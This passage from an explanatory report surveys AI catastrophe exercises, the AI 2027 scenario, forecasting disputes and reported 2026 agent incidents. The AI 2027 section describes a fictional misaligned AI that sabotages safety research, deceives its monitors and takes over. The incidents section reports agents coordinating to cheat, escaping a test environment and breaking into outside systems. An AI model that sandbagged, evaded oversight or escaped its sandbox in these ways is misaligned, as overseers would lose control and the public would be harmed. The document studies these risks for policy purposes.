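| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | When to treat the attacks as a national crisis |

The totals in the table overlap. RAND's 2026 report on loss of control covers games held between June 2025 and February 2026, some of which used a scenario called Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) includes games that used the same scenario between April 2025 and May 2026, so some games are probably in both reports. The 17 European games, which RAND held between October 2025 and February 2026, may also appear in other rows.

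The column adds up to 99 games, but some reports may cover the same games, and their descriptions allow for a total of as few as 57. RAND claims in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has now run hundreds of simulations. If all of those were games of this kind, fewer than half appear in these reports.

Players in several scenarios had trouble deciding whether to believe AI companies. In Two Moonshots, the president's advisers had to judge a company's claim to have built AGI while the company was asking for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players' advice also depended on how they defined AGI and how long they thought they had to act. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

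The same players disagreed about which danger was worse. Some feared falling behind China more than they feared the technology, and wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Others were more worried about safety, and would have given up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Both groups were trying to prevent a catastrophe, so persuading officials to take catastrophe seriously would not have settled which policy to choose.

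In each of the three European exercises, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals misused FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly supported. The ministers could not assess the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that the government had failed.

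In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, which anyone could download and run. The government could no longer press a single company to fix the problem. Players also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis at all, so they recommended agreeing in advance on what would count as one. NATO's players in the Cold War game had similarly argued about which stage of the crisis they had reached.

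Players in very different scenarios concluded that governments need their own experts who can evaluate AI. RAND helped design all these exercises, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had designed them. But the recommendation is easy to defend without the scenarios, because officials who regulate AI or buy it for the government would also benefit from knowing whether a company's claims are true.

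*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with a total of 119 participants. The participants disagreed about whether AI merely helps people who already want biological weapons or changes the threat completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They ranked better surveillance for new diseases as the most important need, and this would also help with a natural pandemic.

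Other findings mostly identify problems without solving them. In the economic games, players in nearly every session warned that workers could lose their jobs much faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They also pointed out that income tax would raise less money just as more people needed help. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) attributes the success of foreign propaganda in that scenario largely to people's existing distrust of the government and AI companies. Identifying the foreign source faster would not by itself restore their trust.

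### Intelligence Rising

RAND's players respond to a crisis written by the designers, while players in Intelligence Rising, a separate game about the future of AI, help create the crisis. They represent governments and companies developing AI. Over several turns, they decide what to build, what rules to adopt and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences.

The game began in 2018 as role-play without a fixed structure. Its designers wrote the first full set of rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, tested an online version from April 2020 and returned to playing in person in 2022. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. It found that races to develop AI were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for reducing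 catastrophic risks, and that the interests of companies were hard to reconcile with those of countries.

An invented example shows how players can create a danger that none of them wants. Two companies each decide whether to test a powerful AI system before releasing it. A company gains 100 points for being first, and both lose 500 if there is a disaster. If both test, each has an even chance of being first and the risk of disaster is 2%. If only one tests, the other will be first and the risk rises to 6%. If neither tests, each again has an even chance of being first, but the risk is 10%. The table shows a company's expected points.

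| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 40 | −30 |
| Company does not test | 70 | 0 |

Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and expect 0 points instead of the 40 they could have had. But if each company would lose 2,000 points in a disaster, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Whether players race can therefore depend on how bad they think a disaster would be, and the players in Two Moonshots disagreed about this too.

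A Day After exercise cannot show this process, because the disaster happens whatever the players do. Intelligence Rising can, but its results depend on its rules, so they are better evidence of how a race could happen than of how often one would. People who play competing companies and governments have a reason to race from the start, and real executives may be more cautious or under more pressure. The game was also still developing during the 43 sessions.

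### Pre-mortems and rehearsals at AI companies

Other organisations have begun to imagine AI disasters in advance. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism, and Axios reported that AI companies were holding rehearsals. A pre-mortem focuses on how the disaster came about, which many RAND players had little time to discuss. It cannot show whether officials could cope once an attack had begun.

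Companies can fix some of the gaps a rehearsal might expose more easily than governments can. Robot Insurgency players noted that most people with the expertise to analyse a rogue AI agent work in the private sector. A company can also cut off access to its own model without anyone's permission. If a rehearsal showed that staff did not know who could authorise this, their managers could settle the question the next day. But a company has less reason than a public body to publish an embarrassing result, so outsiders may not learn what went wrong or whether anyone fixed it.

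### How much the AI exercises show

RAND chose many of its players because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so they may have been more concerned about the danger than most officials. Their experience also varied widely. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency sessions. Everyone in the fourth session had worked in government, but nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts. The Societal Warfare players included law students, who can point out gaps in a plan but are a poor guide to how a cabinet secretary would behave.

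Most of the findings are lists of things players said they wanted, without having to pay for them or choose between them. With a budget of $10 billion, a group might have dropped one of its requests, and RAND would have learned much more about its priorities. Notetakers also had to decide which parts of a discussion to record, and in the economic report an internal AI tool combined their notes before people checked the result.

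A scenario's design can also produce its main finding. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in Robot Insurgency, and the players concluded that the government needed to identify attackers faster. That conclusion is sensible, but the scenario made any other unlikely. The players also could not name the systems they wanted to shut down, which is more informative because it reflects what officials and analysts actually know about American infrastructure.

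None of the games shows how likely a loss of control is, because the designers assume that it happens. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Early on, he reported that the team had run 52 sessions, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, but the number of sessions has no bearing on how probable the assumed event is. In 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests, which is some evidence about the risk, but those incidents were far smaller than the one in the scenario.

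Players can easily lose this distinction during a session. Robot Insurgency is set only 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present, which makes the story easier to believe. A player could reasonably leave with a better idea of what to prepare but expect the scenario to happen sooner than is likely. RAND has published no measurements of players' estimates before and after the AI exercises, so it is unclear how common this is.

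RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work partly with gifts from donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Several of them also support other work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. Still, money can affect which disasters researchers study. Four sessions about rogue AI agents provide little evidence about whether officials should spend their limited time on those agents, an earthquake or a bank failure.

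It is also unclear whether the AI exercises have changed any policy. RAND could ask players a year later what they had done differently and check their answers against budgets and plans. It could also invite twice as many officials as it has room for, choose at random who plays first, and compare the two groups before the second one plays. That comparison would show whether the exercise changed people's estimates or their preparations, but not whether the new estimates were right.

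Smith and colleagues have suggested a simpler improvement, which is to let some players in future runs of Robot Insurgency identify the attacker quickly or start with critical infrastructure already protected. If they still cannot contain the AI agents, the government will know that those two investments are not enough. That finding would be more useful than having another group of players recommend the same investments.

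## AI 2027, a published scenario of losing control of AI

RAND's AI exercises reach about a dozen players at a time. On 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors instead published a month-by-month account of an imagined AI disaster on a public website. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems that do AI research could, by December 2027, produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of its two endings, people lose control of that AI and nearly everyone dies.

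### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to AGI might go. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a rougher scenario that got many things wrong but anticipated American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by co-author Scott Alexander, reports that Kokotajlo founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, to produce a sequel to the 2021 scenario.

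Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made the first draft in early 2024. *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), a later interview, includes his description of how the team divided the work. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they scrapped the whole story and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts.

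The website also carries supporting forecasts of computing power, security, the arrival of AI that outperforms human programmers, the speed of progress after that, and the goals AI systems might have. Lifland said the story came out of the computing power forecast and, for the most part, the goals forecast. But the team finished the forecasts of when such AI would arrive and how fast progress would then be near the end, when moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so these mainly explain the team's reasoning. The date came largely from Kokotajlo's judgement, since 2027 was his median estimate for AGI when they started writing.

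### From automated research to a vote

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own research. The scenario measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
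| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI does much of the routine programming |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AI agents, and China steals the model a month later |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AI programs better than any human |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 | AI does research better than any human |

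The multiplier applies only to algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to growth in computing power, which continues at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast. Limited computing power also slows the research itself. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before because the copies must share the computers they need for experiments.

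Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. OpenBrain trains it mostly by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. As a result, it pursues success and further AI research and treats OpenBrain's rules as an obstacle. It secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

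OpenBrain's staff find signs of this but no proof. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Monitors of its internal activity keep detecting ideas about deception and AI takeover, but these monitors are known to give false alarms. Like the American officials in Roberta Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, the staff have several ambiguous signals and good reasons to discount each one.

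In October 2027 somebody leaks a memo about these findings to The New York Times, and the government sets up an oversight committee with the company. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China's leading company is only two months behind. The story then splits, depending on how the committee votes.

### The two endings

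If the committee votes to carry on, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, and officials and managers come to rely on Agent-5 for almost everything. Robots build factories that build more robots. American and Chinese AI systems negotiate what looks like a peace treaty, but both are misaligned, and the treaty serves their own goals. In 2030, once the AI can run the economy without people, it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

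If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI. OpenBrain has only a few months to test its new methods and cannot be sure they work, but they do, and people stay in charge.

The team wrote the disaster first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for a better outcome from the same starting point. Lifland told Filan that they had tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving the problem took longer than two or three months, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. The attempt helped them see how much their hope depended on the problem being easy. It is weaker evidence about the world than about their beliefs, because an outcome can be hard to imagine and still happen.

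### Why they wrote one detailed story

Lifland thought many people warned of an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked out what it would look like. A specific story gives critics something to disagree with, and readers find it more pressing than an abstract argument. Writing one also made the team settle questions they could otherwise have left open, as Kahn had said scenarios should. For instance, they had to choose goals for Agent-4, even though Lifland thought their choice had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

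Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", whereas Kahn and Wiener denied that they were predicting anything in particular. Predictive accuracy is difficult to achieve in a story. Lifland gave the example of a startling event that has a 3% chance of happening in any month. An author who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave the event out every month, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. That would make the story too calm, but an author who includes the event in a particular month will almost certainly get the month wrong.

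The year in the title caused the most confusion. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote to the original that the story shows "something like our mode", while their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027. The team moved this point from the footnote to the main page in November 2025, seven months after publication.

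### Who read it

Lifland said the size of the response was near the 90th percentile of his expectations. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, had recommended the scenario on its website. The team had also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed that few good ones arrived.

Some readers were frightened and then moved on. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat told Kokotajlo in an interview that he spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts after reading AI 2027, then set it aside because he had to write about tariffs and the new pope and his children needed him. He wasn't in denial, since he went on to discuss the danger at length. But readers who have no decisions to make about AI can do little with such a warning except worry.

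The most senior official known to have read Kokotajlo's paper is Vice President JD Vance, who mentioned it when Douthat interviewed him in May 2025. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. OpenBrain's managers have the same worry in the scenario.

Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and the scenario's fame probably helped him get invited. But nobody has publicly connected a law, a budget or a company's decision to *AI 2027*. Vance's answer suggests that an official can read the story with interest without changing his view.

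### Comparing the story with events

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of progress in the scenario was taking about 18 months.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
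| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The gap between American companies was 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them | Broadly right |

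The programming score had been 72% at the start, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted improvement by the deadline. Other forecasters also overestimated the score. Participants in a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. The same participants underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

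The team got the 65% by averaging the predictions by category, because nearly half of them concern computing power. Averaging them individually gives 75%. The team deserves credit for choosing the less flattering figure, but it was still assessing its own predictions.

In a second assessment in the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' research into a national project in mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this and recorded it as a clear miss.

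The same update explains a simple way to predict when AI will replace programmers at a leading company. It uses "uplift", the number of times faster that programmers work with AI than without it. If u is the uplift today, u − 1 is the improvement due to AI, and the team assumes that this improvement doubles every d months. Kokotajlo thinks AI could replace the programmers at an uplift of about 20, which is an improvement of 19. The number of months until then is:

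d × log₂(19/(u − 1))

With Kokotajlo's estimates of an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, the formula gives about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. But today's uplift is uncertain. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, while METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downward. With an uplift of 1.04, the formula gives about 44 months, or the spring of 2030. Keeping the uplift at 2 but raising the doubling time to 10 months has nearly the same effect.

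The table below lists some of the dates people have given. They refer to different events, so only the rows for AGI are roughly comparable, and even those use different definitions. The third row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AGI | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI could replace a leading company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
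| Lifland, early 2026 | AGI | About 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI | 2050 |

The last date comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of prediction, gave a median of 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave an 80% chance. They also use a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. None of the dates in the table has passed, so nobody can yet say which is closest. Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

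Since the summer of 2026, the team has also assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as technically possible. So if governments or companies slow it down, milestones that arrive late will not show that the forecasts were wrong.

### Objections to the scenario

Critics point out that a story with so many linked steps is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and that its detail may make it seem more likely when each added detail makes it less likely (the conjunction fallacy). Lifland accepts that most of the details are unlikely, but replies that the team tried to get the main points right and filled in the rest because a story needs it. The biological weapon is one such detail, since he thinks humanity's fate would already be settled once everyone relied on misaligned AI. His reply is sound but limited, because the ending that frightens readers most, in which AI kills everyone, is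 also a detail. Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would do this, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

The dates also caused misunderstanding. Lifland said readers focused on 2027 more than the team had expected, partly because of the title. Dates are still very useful because they let the team grade the scenario against events, which would have been impossible for a story set "within a few decades". The team could have kept the dates and avoided much of the misunderstanding by giving the website another name and putting their median forecasts at the top.

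Some of the sharpest criticism concerns the model behind the dates. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, and the team expected each doubling to come faster than the one before. If every doubling takes four months, the tasks get about 1,000 times longer in 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into the same 40 months. A critic writing as titotal attacked the model in 2025. Lifland told Filan that the team had changed it in response to some of titotal's points, although Lifland thought titotal was too dismissive of such forecasting in general. The team also found an error in a published graph.

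FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast, recalls predicting from the start that AI would take about three times as long to surpass human programmers as the rest of the team expected. The team has since conceded that it overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. AI Futures Project explains that, at the time, METR had not yet published an experiment in which developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI.

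Finally, the story might encourage the race it warns against. A reader who sees China steal American AI and stay two months behind could decide that the United States must go faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events would not happen. In the story, racing leads to the disaster, and the team states that slowing down is the better choice.

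But a reader can accept the story's rivalry with China and doubt its misalignment. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the administration can oppose any slowdown as dangerous because it treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The administration held that view independently of *AI 2027*, so the story probably did little to create it and did little to change it.

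### Whether an AI catastrophe is improbable

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) says he thinks the whole subject belongs to a long line of false alarms. He recalls that after the First World War, a British prime minister and others warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells announced that the end of life was near, and the diplomat Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union certain. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war, but the Cold War ended with almost no shooting.

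Mueller adds that people who warn about AI have learned to protect themselves from being proved wrong. If they say AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity within a decade and nothing happens, they can claim to have been 90% right.

His examples are strong evidence against people who were certain of disaster, but much weaker evidence against anyone who gives a probability of 10%. If ten earlier disasters each had an independent 10% chance of happening, there was about a 35% chance that none of them would. Some of his cases are also less comforting than he suggests. The next war did not destroy European civilisation, but it killed tens of millions of people. And survivors will always find that past predictions of human extinction were false, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct one.

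Mueller is right that one outcome cannot refute a forecast of 10%. A forecaster can answer this by making many smaller, checkable predictions, as Kokotajlo's team did. However, most of those predictions are about AI's capabilities and revenue, and AI could advance exactly on schedule and still do what people want. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claims about alignment in the same way, and the disaster in the story depends on those claims.

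Paul Christiano is at the other extreme. He helped invent one of the main methods for training AI models and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures he gave in November 2026. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expects sensible policies to reduce the risk but leave it exceptionally high. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of its products, though he has also spent his career on this problem.

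An example with invented numbers shows how informed people can reach such different estimates. Suppose a takeover requires that AI learns to do AI research by itself, is misaligned, is not noticed and stopped in time, and is then able to take control. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened, gets 41% for all four. Someone who gives each 50% gets 6%, and someone who gives each 20% gets 0.16%. Moderate disagreements about each step thus produce final estimates that differ by a factor of more than 200. The final estimates of the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate differed by almost as much.

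Most of the methods described so far are meant for disasters that everyone agrees are unlikely. Kahn defended studying improbable wars because their harm would be so great. Christiano does not need this defence, because he thinks the danger from AI is likely enough to deserve action on any reasonable view. Mueller would probably reject it, because he thinks people have used it to justify a century of needless fear. Whether a vivid story corrects complacency or adds to an exaggeration depends on whether Christiano or Mueller is right about the facts, which better storytelling cannot settle.

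### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 companies began to report AI agents going well beyond what anyone had authorised. *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026) describes the best-known case, from June and July. It reports that OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on an impossible task, with some of its usual safety measures relaxed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they began using a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to cheat. At least 700 of them broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

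Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Further incidents involving agents and government websites followed later in the year.

The incidents support part of *AI 2027* by showing that agents can pursue a high score using means their developers have forbidden, and can work together in large numbers to do it. They are much weaker evidence for the later chapters, in which Agent-4 behaves well in tests and hides its aims for months. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke the rules during a test and got caught. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but he says the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take control.

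The companies responded within weeks. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and outside security tests. In September, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a planned release.

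These pauses were temporary, but they fit poorly with how AI 2027 describes competition. In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to pause because a rival is two months behind. OpenAI had rivals at least that close and paused anyway. Pausing may have been easier for OpenAI because Anthropic was also holding back some work, and because nobody was asking OpenAI to stop for as long as OpenBrain's worried researchers wanted.

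On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In AI 2027, the government goes further and places its own people on the committee that runs OpenBrain.

### Real incidents and invented ones

*AI 2027* had been public for about 15 months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and no company is known to have stopped training because of the scenario. The incidents led to several pauses within about ten weeks. Like the anthrax letters that followed the Dark Winter exercise, they gave decision makers a reason to act immediately.

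The comparison somewhat favors the incidents, because OpenAI could see that its own agents had done the damage and could stop its own training without anyone's permission. A story about a fictional company gave OpenAI no such obvious step to take. The story may also have helped people understand the later incidents by making the idea of uncontrolled agents familiar, but its effect would be very hard to separate from that of everything else written about AI.

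Kokotajlo has used the Hugging Face attack to explain how the danger from AI could grow. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that the attack involved a group of about a thousand agents, and that companies that automate AI research will have groups hundreds of times larger. He put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The attack gave the senators a real example of agents working together against instructions, but they still had to take his word for how the danger would grow, because an incident can only show what AI has already done.

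Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote an assessment of AI risk for the US government, doubt that incidents on this scale will be enough. They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that they expect an AI agent will eventually kill people, perhaps through a blackout that leaves 93 million without power for a month and causes two million deaths. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would then negotiate directly. But the brothers say neither country could yet check whether the other had stopped, so even frightened leaders might be unable to make a lasting deal. Engineers would need to develop ways of checking before the disaster, when fewer people feel urgency.

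Waiting for a deadly incident is also dangerous. Many players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise concluded that the first one might be too large to contain. Christiano thinks that as early as 2027, a group of AI agents could try to overthrow a government and might succeed.

Public opinion has moved much further than the law. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cited polls in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin thinks would be hard to get at the present level of concern. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting AI models from theft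 and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress.
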